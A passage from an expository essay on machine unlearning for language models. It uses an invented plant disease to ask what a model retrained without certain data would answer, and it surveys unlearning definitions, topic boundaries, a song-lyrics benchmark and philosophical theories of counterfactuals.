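# How a Model Would Answer If Its Training Data on a Topic Had Been Removed

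## The question, and the model retrained without the data

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on some of its data. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, want it mainly because people ask them to remove personal data and because some subjects seem too dangerous for a model to explain. In both cases, the usual target is the model that training without the data would have produced. Unlearning therefore raises the question, for any query, of how that model would have answered.

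An invented case makes the question concrete. A developer trains a language model on 1,000,000 documents. Of these, 1,000 are about tarn blight, a plant disease that does not exist outside this example, and 200 others mention it in passing, in a list of leaf diseases, say, or a seed catalogue. The developer now wants the model to behave as though it had never seen the 1,000 documents. Consider three queries:

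- Q1 asks for the name of the organism that causes tarn blight. The 1,000 documents give it as *Morvella pallida*, an arbitrary name that no amount of reading about other diseases would reveal.
- Q2 asks at what temperature tarn blight stops growing. The documents give 31 °C. Its relatives, which many other documents describe, stop growing between 28 and 32 °C, so a well-read stranger to tarn blight would guess about right.
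- Q3 asks how fungal diseases spread from plant to plant. Thousands of other documents cover this.

A model trained without the 1,000 documents should answer Q3 much as before and would probably answer Q2 with a temperature near 30 °C. On Q1, unless one of the 200 passing mentions gives the name, the model might make up a Latin name, use a relative's, say that it does not know, or deny that the disease exists. Language models do all of these things, and knowing only that a model never saw the documents is not enough to predict which it would do.

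### Training, and training again

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across a very large body of text, and it gets most of its factual knowledge from this stage. In post-training, developers train it on much smaller collections, such as sample instructions with good replies and human ratings of replies, until it answers questions as an assistant would. Post-training also affects whether the model guesses or admits ignorance when it lacks the facts to answer a question.

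The forget set is the training examples that the developer names for removal, here the 1,000 documents. The retain set is the training examples that stay, here 999,000 documents, including the 200 passing mentions. Retraining from scratch means discarding the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), starting with new random ones, and running the same training procedure on only the retain set. The result is the retrained model. A removal counterfactual is a claim about what the model would output on a query if it had not been trained on the forget set.

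Unlearning methods are needed mainly because retraining a large language model takes too much compute to be practical. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls it computationally intractable. The methods instead start from the existing model and try to get close to the retrained one, which in most cases nobody has trained.

### Privacy and hazardous knowledge

The question first arose over privacy. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, requires whoever controls personal data to erase it "without undue delay" where one of several listed grounds applies. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators, and its *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (2025) treats erasure as covering both the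 personal data used in training and that data's influence on the model. According to *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of an EDPB opinion, regulators may also order the erasure of a whole dataset or of the model itself, and the possibility of retraining is relevant to whether such an order is proportionate.

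The extent of the duty in an ordinary case is unsettled. *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, distinguishes between removing a record's influence on an existing model and the simpler practice of leaving the record out of future training runs. It says retraining is usually the wrong response to an individual request, but concedes that this position is untested in enforcement.

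The newer motive for unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) discuss unlearning as a way to keep models from helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They consider it much less promising for this purpose than for privacy, partly because a model may rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless knowledge it kept.

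The two motives lead to different queries. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) begins with an email in which UK Biobank, a store of genetic and medical records from half a million people, told researchers that some participants had withdrawn. In the paper's example, a model learns to diagnose disease from *n* patients, and one patient withdraws. Doctors still ask the model about new patients, and the other *n* − 1 records still cover those questions well. The patient who withdrew wants only that their record leave no trace, regardless of how good the model's answers are.

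With a hazardous topic, the developer cares most about how the model answers questions about that topic, and these are the questions whose relevant data has been removed. If tarn blight were dangerous, Q1 would be the main concern and Q3 would be a check for collateral damage. The contrast with privacy is not perfect, since removal also takes away the data relevant to a question about one private person's address. But such questions are a peripheral part of the privacy problem, whereas they make up most of the problem with hazardous knowledge.

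### From matching predictions to matching distributions

The retraining standard goes back to 2015, when Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They called for systems that, after a deletion, "run as if the data had never existed". They considered unlearning complete if the unlearned system gives the same prediction as the retrained system on every possible input, and they measured completeness as the share of test inputs on which the two agree.

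Cao and Yang's method suited learning algorithms that depend on the training data only through a small number of sums. For example, if 40 of the 200 malicious programs in a malware detector's training data contain a certain feature, the detector estimates the chance of finding that feature in malware as 40/200. Deleting one program that has the feature subtracts one from each count, and the new estimate, 39/199, is exactly what retraining would produce. On Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, they unlearned a sample in under a second, while retraining took 26 hours.

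A version of Q1 arises even in this simple setting. If only the deleted program contained a certain feature, every count for that feature is zero after the subtraction, and the formula for the chance that a program with the feature is malicious gives zero divided by zero. Programmers commonly avoid this by adding a small constant to each count. For a program with no other features, a tiny constant gives roughly even odds of malware, while a huge one gives the overall share of malware in the training data. The remaining data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of constant.

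Cao and Yang were explicit that completeness is separate from correctness, so an incorrect prediction does not count against it if the unlearned and retrained systems both make it. They also recognized that, because of randomness, the same algorithm run twice on the same data may produce two different models. They therefore accepted an unlearned system that matches any one of the possible retrained systems.

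Ginart and colleagues replaced this with a stricter condition, which applies to all the possible models at once. In the version for a whole forget set, an unlearning procedure is exact if

$$U(A(D), F, D) \;\overset{d}{=}\; A(D \setminus F).$$

Here $D$ is the full training set, $F$ the forget set and $D \setminus F$ the retain set. $A$ is the randomized training procedure, so $A(D)$ is the original model and $A(D \setminus F)$ the retrained one. $U$ is the unlearning procedure, which starts from the original model and can use the forget set and the full data. The sign $\overset{d}{=}$ means "equal in distribution", so both sides produce each possible model with the same probability. The equality must hold for every training set and every forget set.

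Retraining meets this condition trivially. A "model" that just prints its training data would also meet it, as long as it prints only the remaining records after a deletion. Ginart and colleagues used a case like this to show that deletion and privacy are different properties. The case also shows that the condition places few limits on what a model's outputs can contain.

Exact equality is out of reach for most practical methods. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, worked with a relaxed version that borrows from differential privacy, a standard for limiting how much any one person's record can alter a published result. Write $M_U$ for the unlearned model and $M_R$ for the retrained model. The procedure is an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning procedure if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

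$$\Pr[M_R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_U \in S] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[M_U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_R \in S] + \delta.$$

$\Pr[M_R \in S]$ is the probability that retraining produces a model in $S$. $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a small additional difference. When both are zero, the condition reduces to exact unlearning. For example, suppose $S$ is the set of all models that reply "I don't know" to Q1, and 30% of retrained models do so. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, between about 26% and 34% of unlearned models must give that reply.

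Neel and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind for convex models, a mathematically well-behaved class that excludes modern neural networks. Their method takes a few extra training steps after each deletion and then adds random noise to the weights. For language models, the definition is mostly an ideal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) still defend it in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*. They want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at the retrained model, and to find other names for training a model to refuse or suppressing particular outputs.

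### What the definition fixes and what it leaves open

Since $S$ may be any set of models, the guarantee applies to every query and every answer. The definition therefore constrains Q1 by requiring an unlearned model to give each possible answer about as often as retrained models do. But the formulas contain no term for whether an answer is correct or sensible. They would hold equally well if every retrained model named a relative of *Morvella pallida*, if every one declined to answer, or if every one produced nonsense.

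A model retrained without the data may answer with nonsense. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports how several models replied to a question from TOFU, a benchmark that tests unlearning on invented authors. The model used as the gold standard repeated text instead of giving a meaningful answer. An unlearning method that copied it exactly would have met the standard while producing a reply that no developer would choose.

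Conversely, an unlearned model that always replies "I don't know" to Q1 and Q2 may look successful to its developer, but it has failed if retrained models usually answer Q2 with something near 30 °C. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) states that wherever the retrained model gets an example right through generalization, the unlearned model should get it right too. Unlearning needs to remove only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set.

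Under this definition, the answer to Q1 depends on the training procedure, so anyone who wants to know the answer must either run that procedure or predict what it would do. Either way, they must first settle three things.

The retrained model depends on which data are removed. Removing only the 1,000 documents leaves the 200 passing mentions, and if even one of them names the organism, the retrained model may answer Q1 correctly. A developer worried about the topic would presumably want to remove those mentions too, which is topic-level removal.

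The developer also has to decide what else stays fixed. They could train for fewer steps or fill the gap with 1,000 other documents, and could keep or drop a sample question about tarn blight in post-training. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) records critics' objection that retraining can itself produce different distributions of models. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard assumes a model's behaviour depends only on which data it trained on. They trained language models on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to each. The resulting loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20% depending on the order.

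Chance affects the results of retraining even when the order is the same. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to small open models and repeated the retraining without the facts to be forgotten. In nine comparisons out of ten, scores on individual facts shifted between repeats by up to 0.93 nats (a unit of log-probability), enough to multiply or divide a probability by about 2.5. They conclude that a single retrained model is one possible result of retraining and "not a unique counterfactual".

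The last determines any answer that the retain set does not cover. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, asked what a language model should think Joe Biden is, if not a politician, and argued that the counterfactual of never having seen the data "can technically be undefined" even when the forget set is perfectly clear. Some recent methods supply their own answer. *CiPO* (2026) asks what the model would say if it had never encountered the knowledge, then prompts the original model to write a reply with the facts changed. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) has developers specify the response in advance, for instance a refusal with reasons. For Q1, the *CiPO* prompt would produce a false name for the organism, and the other method would produce a polite refusal. Neither reply is evidence of what a model trained on the other 999,000 documents would output.

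## Which training data count as removed

A request to remove "the tarn blight data" could cover only the 1,000 listed documents, or also the 200 passing mentions. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have used one word for two aims that need different methods and tests. They propose "untraining" for undoing the effect of the listed examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour those examples represent. Yoon and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for almost the opposite case. Calling the first aim "example-level removal" and the second "topic-level removal" avoids this conflict.

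### Two retrained models

Example-level removal is the aim in the definitions of Ginart, Neel and their colleagues, whose target is $A(D \setminus F)$. For topic-level removal, Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a second definition. Let $F^{\text{full}}$ be the complete set of examples in $D$ that capture some concept or behaviour, and let the forget set $F$ be a representative part of it, or all of it. The unlearning procedure $U$ succeeds if

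$$U(A(D), F, D) \;\approx\; A(D \setminus F^{\text{full}}),$$

where $\approx$ means that the two sides are hard to tell apart in distribution. The authors deliberately leave the measure of closeness open. The procedure receives only $F$, but it has to reach the model trained without any of $F^{\text{full}}$, so it must generalize from the examples someone listed to the ones nobody did. If $F$ already contains everything, the two targets are the same.

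For tarn blight, $F$ has 1,000 documents and $F^{\text{full}}$ has 1,200. Example-level removal leaves a retain set of 999,000 documents, and topic-level removal leaves 998,800. Suppose three of the 200 passing mentions are seed catalogues that print the organism's name in brackets. Training on the larger retain set might produce a model that answers Q1 correctly in 40% of runs, while training on the smaller one practically never does. Under Neel and colleagues' condition with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, an unlearned model must give the right name in at least 35% of runs to match the first retrained model and in at most 1% to match the second, so no procedure can match both. On Q2 and Q3 the two retrained models would probably agree.

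A test that suits one aim can mislead about the other. A membership inference attack tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. If the attack fails on all 1,000 documents, the developer has some evidence of example-level removal. But Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the model may still answer questions on the subject using what it learned from the other 200. Methods designed for one aim also do not work well for the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for a fully known forget set failed badly when only part of the corrupted data was known.

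A partial forget set also does not determine the topic. The 1,000 documents are examples of writing about tarn blight, but also of writing about fungal diseases and about plants. A procedure that generalized to fungal diseases would remove the answer to Q3. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a forget set smaller than $F^{\text{full}}$ does not determine a unique behaviour, so the developer has to define the topic's boundary some other way.

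### When removing examples changes nothing

How much example-level removal does depends on how much the model owed to those examples. Triantafillou and colleagues describe this with two quantities. One is the memorization score, which Vitaly Feldman introduced in 2020. For a training example with input $x_i$ and correct output $y_i$, it is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

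The first term is the chance that a model $f$ trained on everything gets the example right, and the second is the chance for a model trained on everything except that example. The other quantity, cross-influence, measures the effect of example $i$ on a different example $j$:

$$\text{xinf}(i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j].$$

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Only one of the 1,000 documents names the village where tarn blight first appeared. Of 100 models trained on everything, 90 correctly complete the sentence naming the village, compared with 2 of 100 trained without that document, so its memorization score is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. Another document gives the organism's name, as all the others do. With or without this document in the training set, 95 of 100 models complete the name correctly, so its score is zero.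 A third document is a glossary which explains that growers call the disease "grey collar". With the glossary in the training set, 70 of 100 models correctly complete a grower's letter about grey collar, and without it 50 do, so the glossary's cross-influence on the letter is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20.

Removing examples with low memorization and cross-influence scores leaves the model unchanged. If the examples have high memorization scores but little cross-influence, the model loses only those examples. If both scores are high, its answers elsewhere also get worse. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that when the model memorized none of the examples in a forget set, the right example-level procedure is to do nothing. Topic-level removal might still require a large change to the same model.

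An image classifier can learn enough from the remaining images to classify every removed one correctly. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) searched for the sets of training images that are hardest to unlearn. It reports that models retrained without these images misclassified none of them, whereas models retrained without randomly chosen images misclassified 5.76% of the removed images.

Both scores measure the effect of removing one example at a time, which can be small when many documents repeat the same information. Each of the 1,000 documents that give the organism's name scores zero on it because the other 999 also give it. But removing all 1,000 would remove nearly every source of the name. Low scores for individual documents in a forget set therefore do not show that removing the whole set would change nothing.

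Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, use a version of the score for language models that removes the whole forget set at once. They take the logarithm of the average probability that models trained on everything give a text, and subtract the same quantity for models trained without the forget set. If the probability of "*Morvella pallida*" drops from 0.8 to 0.00001, the score is ln(80,000), or about 11.3 nats. They also tested gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget set less probable. A German–English translation model lost similar examples elsewhere in its training data along with the forget set, while similar examples from outside the training data hardly changed. Gradient ascent on the 1,000 documents could therefore also weaken some of the 200 mentions, and the result might not match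 either retrained model.

Measuring these quantities exactly means training many models for each example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, said this would take too much computation, so they estimated closely related values from models trained on random subsets of the data. They also found that memorization improved accuracy on new examples, which fits Feldman's theory that rare and atypical cases make up a significant share of natural data. A model would depend on particular documents for a subject such as a rare disease described in 0.1% of its training set.

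Differential privacy is another case where removal requires no change to the model, but only for small forget sets. Suppose a developer trains with a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so that adding or removing one document changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, about 1.1. The developer can then delete one document and leave the model as it is. For $k$ documents the standard bound becomes $k\varepsilon$, so for the 1,000 tarn blight documents the permitted factor is $e^{100}$, which is too large to be a useful limit.

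The difficulty of removing data also depends on how much the forget set differs from the data that is kept, called the retain set. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) studied models whose training problem has a single best solution in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*. When the forget set resembles the retain set, further training plus random noise can remove a constant fraction of the data. When the two sets are very different, removing even one example this way can take longer than retraining. Their assumptions exclude large language models, but the result suggests that an isolated, unusual topic may be among the harder ones to remove.

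### Keeping a distance from a topic

Another approach is to set a required distance between the training data and the unwanted subject, without insisting that every example go. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2026), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, call this distributional unlearning. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of the unwanted data, $p_2$ the distribution of the data to keep, and $p$ the distribution after editing. The edit has to satisfy

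$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) \ge \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) \le \varepsilon.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \| p) = \sum_x p_1(x) \ln \frac{p_1(x)}{p(x)}$, where $x$ ranges over texts. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as texts that are common under $p_1$ become less probable under $p$. A larger $\alpha$ therefore requires more thorough removal, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ (a different quantity from Neel and colleagues' $\varepsilon$) requires better preservation.

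For bell curves, the trade-off between removing unwanted data and preserving the rest can be calculated exactly. If two curves have variance 1, with the unwanted data centred at 0 and the data to keep centred at 2, the divergence between them is half the squared distance between their centres, or 2. An edited distribution that matches the kept data therefore diverges from the unwanted data by 2 and from the kept data by 0. Moving its centre to 3 raises its divergence from the unwanted data to 4.5, but also raises its divergence from the kept data to 0.5.

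A developer may be able to reach the required distance by deleting only part of a domain, because a few distinctive examples often account for much of the domain's statistical influence. In tests on toxic comments, spam messages and photographs, Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo obtained strong effects, such as halving accuracy on the forget set, while deleting 15–82% less data than full removal would. These tests involved broad categories, for which accuracy falls as examples are removed. Partial deletion may not work for a single fact, since one surviving seed catalogue might be enough for a model to answer Q1.

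The condition also stops being informative when removal is complete. Suppose that half of all sentences about tarn blight name the organism and the other half describe leaf damage in general terms. In the edited data, the general sentences have probability 0.1 and the sentences with the name have probability $q$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{q} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}.$$

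This comes to about 3.9 for $q = 0.001$ and about 7.4 for $q = 10^{-6}$. At $q = 0$ it is infinite, so the edited data meet the removal condition for every $\alpha$. If $p$ also equals $p_2$, the preservation condition holds with $\varepsilon = 0$. By this measure, deleting every sentence that names the organism counts as perfect removal.

None of this determines how a model trained on the edited data would answer Q1. If questions about the cause of tarn blight also have probability zero, the probability of any particular answer given the question is zero divided by zero, as it was for the malware detector's missing feature. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo prove bounds on how well models trained on edited data predict the two kinds of text. But predicting the removed text badly only means giving the true name a low probability, so the bounds don't determine which other answers get the remaining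 probability.

### Where a topic ends

To remove a topic, a developer must decide whether each related document belongs to it, and some of these decisions have no obvious answer. For hazardous subjects, the most important example is background knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Suppose 5,000 documents describe the relatives of *Morvella pallida*, including the temperatures at which they stop growing. Farmers and botanists need this material, but a model can also use it to guess the answer to Q2. If the developer counts these documents as part of the topic, the retain set shrinks to 993,800 documents and the retrained model loses its best basis for a temperature near 30 °C. If the developer keeps them, the retrained model will probably still get Q2 right, even with every mention of tarn blight removed.

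The LessWrong post *critique of machine unlearning* argues that a model good at combining separately learned facts cannot unlearn an arbitrary subset of them, only clusters with few connections to other knowledge. It also offers the opinion, without measurements, that much real-world data is too interconnected to be removed this way. Whether or not the post is right about unlearning methods, interconnection makes the boundary of $F^{\text{full}}$ a matter of degree, because documents contribute to an answer to different extents.

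When a document mentions the topic only in passing, it is hard to decide how much of the document to remove. A forty-page seed catalogue may contain a single line about tarn blight. Deleting the catalogue loses everything else in it, while deleting the line means training on an edited document that never existed. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) points out that, in unlearning, even a document that belongs in the forget set (the data to be unlearned) consists largely of common words. Its method compares two assistant models with different knowledge to find the tokens (words or pieces of words) that carry information unique to the forget set, and applies gradient ascent only to those. This spares ordinary language, but the counterfactual becomes a model that never saw certain words in the document, rather than one that never saw the document at all.

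Some forget sets were never fully in the training data. Researchers often neither control nor know what a large model was trained on, and Triantafillou and colleagues note that the forget sets used for dangerous knowledge may not be in the training data at all. If 400 of the 1,000 tarn blight documents were never in the training set, example-level removal applies only to the other 600. If none were, retraining without them just repeats the original training, so the removal counterfactual predicts the original answers. Topic-level removal still makes sense, because the listed documents can serve as samples of a topic that the model learned from other sources. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest broadening their definition to allow for this, though the broader definition would still refer to a set $F^{\text{full}}$ inside training data that the researchers cannot inspect.

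Some abilities seem to have no such set. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, the ability to find outlines in an image, which a model could learn from many different training examples. They exclude such general capabilities from their definition because there may be no natural subset to remove that would give a meaningful retrained model. In the tarn blight case, reading a growth chart is a similar skill, and it might help with Q2. A developer could delete every chart, or every document with numbers in it, but these choices would produce different models, and neither would obviously be the model without the skill.

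### Finding a song in the training data

Song lyrics are a real counterpart to the 200 passing mentions. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) ask which data a developer should pass to the unlearning method after a request to stop a model from reproducing a song or book. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts and 50 books.

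The words of a well-known song appear in many places besides lyrics websites. Lines from *Never Gonna Give You Up* appear in a code file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a food review. In one training corpus, exact matches at least five words long covered 94.2% of the song and came from at least 147 documents. Matching text can also be older than the song. About 20% of *Red Terror* by The Weeknd matches text in a corpus that predates its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A developer asked to remove *Red Terror* would have to decide whether to remove the poem too.

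Jha and colleagues then tested the whole process on six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they selected works that it could partly recite, choosing 50 works for every model but one. They built some forget sets from a keyword search of a training corpus and others from a search for exact matches. As a stress test, they also built forget sets from the same passages they would use to evaluate the model. A passage counted as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigned a probability of at least 0.001 to the next 100. They aimed to make the requested works unextractable without affecting other works, factual knowledge about the requested works or general ability.

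The paper compares three unlearning methods. SimNPO lowers the probability of the forget text. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that gives the true next token a lower score. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the forget text towards a random pattern. The averages below cover only the three models tested with every combination.

| Source of forget set | Method | Drop in extractable passages, requested works | Drop in extractable passages, other works | Average change on general tests (percentage points) |
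|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining corpus | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search, pretraining corpus | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Keyword search, pretraining corpus | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Evaluation passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Evaluation passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Evaluation passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

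The same forget sets from keyword search produced almost no suppression with SimNPO and almost complete suppression with UNDIAL. Whenever suppression was strong, the model also lost most of its ability to recite works it had not been asked to forget. With Llama-3.1-8B and SimNPO, the forget sets found by search reduced recitation of other works by 51–56% and of the requested works by at most 29%.

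Jha and colleagues suspect that works share text in the training corpus, so that suppressing one affects others. Their setup may have contributed, since the text they used to keep the models stable came from Wikipedia and did little to preserve other lyrics. The forget sets also differed in size. The searches covered corpora assembled for the Olmo models, but four of the six models came from other developers and may never have been trained on some of the forget examples. The study measured how far each model ended up from what the requester wanted, which could differ from what a model trained without the 147 documents would recite. It did not retrain any model without the songs.

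### Whether stating the setting is enough

One objection that Triantafillou and colleagues consider to their distinction is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". They reply that both usually start from a list of examples, and that it is unclear whether the terms describe the procedure or its result. Removing one document might change nothing, affect only that document, or take away a whole concept, and "data unlearning" could refer to any of these.

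The other objection is that papers don't need a common vocabulary as long as each one clearly states the problem it studies. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that coordinating definitions across a large and growing literature would take a lot of work, but they argue that it would be worthwhile because researchers could share findings more easily and choose suitable methods and measures for each problem.

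The objection is largely right for a single removal counterfactual, because a paper that specifies the training set, the forget set and the boundary of the topic identifies which data are removed, whatever it calls the task. The reply is stronger for comparisons between papers, where a method may appear to fail only because someone tested it against the wrong retrained model. Neither helps much when the developer has not disclosed the training data. Researchers studying such a model can specify exactly which topic they want to remove, but they cannot list the documents that contain material on it.

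## Which imagined history without the data is the closest one

A developer who has decided to remove exactly the 1,000 tarn blight documents still has to say what happened instead. At least four histories fit the supposition that the model never trained on them:

- (a) The developer deletes the documents and trains on the other 999,000, so training is slightly shorter.
- (b) The developer puts 1,000 other documents in their place, so training is as long as before.
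- (c) The developer also deletes the 200 passing mentions, which leaves 998,800 documents.
- (d) Nobody ever studied the disease, so nobody wrote the documents.

The models in these histories could give different answers to Q1, the question about the organism's name. A few seed catalogues may still print the name in (a), while nobody has ever named the organism in (d). Anyone who asks what the model "would have answered" assumes either that all these histories lead to the same answer or that there is a reason to pick one of them.

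Philosophers call a sentence of the form "if A had happened, C would have happened" a counterfactual. They have a general theory of which imagined history such a sentence refers to, and it uses a similarity ordering, which ranks possible worlds by how close they are to the actual one. They did not develop the theory to describe training data, so the application to tarn blight below is an extrapolation.

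### Stalnaker, Lewis and the closest world

A possible world is a complete way that things might have been, including everything that ever happens in it. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, began with how people decide whether to believe a conditional. They add the "if" part to their beliefs, adjust the other beliefs only as far as consistency requires, and check whether the "then" part comes out true. The matching condition for truth is that the "then" part holds in a world where the "if" part is true and which otherwise differs minimally from the actual world. In symbols, a selection function $f$ takes the supposition $A$ and the actual world $\alpha$ and returns one world:

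$$\text{“If } A\text{, then } C\text{” is true in } \alpha \text{ exactly when } C \text{ is true in } f(A, \alpha).$$

Stalnaker put few formal limits on $f$. One is that $A$ must be true in the selected world. Another is that if $A$ is already true in the actual world, $f$ selects the actual world. So if the developer never trained on the tarn blight documents, the model without them would answer exactly as the existing model does.

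David Lewis published a closely related theory in 1973. As he restated it in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), "if A, then it would be that C" is true if some world where A and C both hold is more similar overall to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. It is also trivially true if A is impossible. When there are closest worlds where A holds, the conditional is true only if C holds in all of them.

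For Q3, the counterfactual is that if the model had not trained on the 1,000 documents, it would explain correctly how fungal diseases spread. In some possible worlds without that training, the model does not explain this correctly, for instance because the developer also lost every other document about fungi. But those worlds differ from the actual world more than the supposition requires. Worlds where the model did not train on the 1,000 documents and explains the spread correctly are closer, so the counterfactual is true.

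The truth condition settles Q3 only because any sensible ranking would give the same result. Lewis called the condition a skeleton because, without a ranking, it does little to predict whether a particular counterfactual is true.

### Whether there is always one closest world

Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. In 1950, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked whether Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi would have been French if the two composers had been compatriots. Each option changes one nationality, and nothing seems to favour either. In a passage that the philosopher Rieger quotes, Quine wondered whether any coherent theory could settle the question.

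Stalnaker's function always returns a single world, so his theory implies conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any possible A and any C, either "if A, it would be that C" or "if A, it would not be that C" is true. Lewis allowed worlds to tie for closest. In his theory, the worlds where both composers are Italian are as close as those where both are French, so "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Bizet would not have been Italian" are both false.

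Stalnaker later replied that similarity is vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, one way of making it precise selects a world where both are Italian, and another selects a world where both are French. Neither counterfactual is then definitely true or false. But one of them is true under each way of making similarity precise, so excluded middle still holds.

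In *What if Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, Shaffer (2016) argues that, whatever the truth conditions turn out to be, people can't choose between supposing that Bizet was Italian and supposing that Verdi was French because the two require equally extensive changes to what people believe. Supposing that both were Dutch requires more changes.

The main intuition behind Lewis's view concerns the word "might". It seems right that Bizet might have been Italian and that Verdi might have been French. But if "might" means "it is false that it would not", excluded middle makes "might" and "would" practically equivalent, and they don't seem to be.

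The intuitions on Stalnaker's side are at least as good. Someone who denies that you would live if you ate a certain mushroom seems to be saying that you would die. Similarly, if a fair coin is never flipped, most people give a 50% chance to "if someone had flipped it, it would have landed heads" and the same to tails. The two claims cannot both be true, so the chance that one of them is true must be 100%, which is hard to explain unless excluded middle holds. In *Talking about worlds*, Mandelkern uses such judgments to defend excluded middle and to reject the definition of "might" that creates a problem for it. The dispute the encyclopedia describes is still going on.

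People who discuss retrained models tend to talk as if Stalnaker were right. When they say there is a 40% chance that the model would have named the organism, they treat the claim that it would have done so as possibly true. On Lewis's view, that claim is false if the model names the organism in only some of the worlds tied for closest.

### Fine's objection and Lewis's four criteria

In his 1973 book, Lewis relied on the everyday idea of overall similarity, which Bennett describes in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* as the one people use to compare faces, houses and towns. Kit Fine found a serious problem with this in 1975. Suppose President Nixon never presses the nuclear button and no nuclear war ever happens. It still seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he presses it and a small fault stops the signal is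 much more like the actual world than one destroyed by nuclear war. Everyday similarity therefore makes an apparently true counterfactual false.

The same thing happens with tarn blight. The existing model correctly names *Morvella pallida* as the cause. In one imagined history, the developer leaves out the 1,000 documents, but a freak computer fault then copies the name into hundreds of others. The resulting model still gives the name, so the outcome is more like the actual one than if the model had never learned it. Judging closeness by everyday similarity therefore implies that the model would have given the name even if the documents had been left out, which is absurd.

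Lewis replied that the ranking behind counterfactuals need not be the one people use when they compare worlds offhand. He proposed to work backwards from counterfactuals whose truth is clear to the ranking that makes them true. He assumed that the laws of nature are deterministic and that the button works perfectly, and he compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses it:

- In $w_1$, everything matches the actual world until shortly before the press. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, in a small violation of the actual laws (Lewis called it a miracle). Events then follow the laws, and war breaks out.
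- In $w_2$, nothing violates the laws. Under determinism, a different present then requires a different past, however far back one goes.
- $w_3$ begins like $w_1$, but a second small miracle stops the signal. There is no war, though Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and a tape has recorded the click.
- $w_4$ also begins like $w_1$, but an enormous miracle then stops the signal and erases every trace of the press, down to the light waves leaving the window. From then on, the world matches the actual one exactly.

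Since war would have followed, $w_1$ has to be the closest. Lewis concluded that the ranking must follow four criteria, in decreasing order of importance:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that exactly matches the actual world as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local and simple violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts, "even in matters that concern us greatly".

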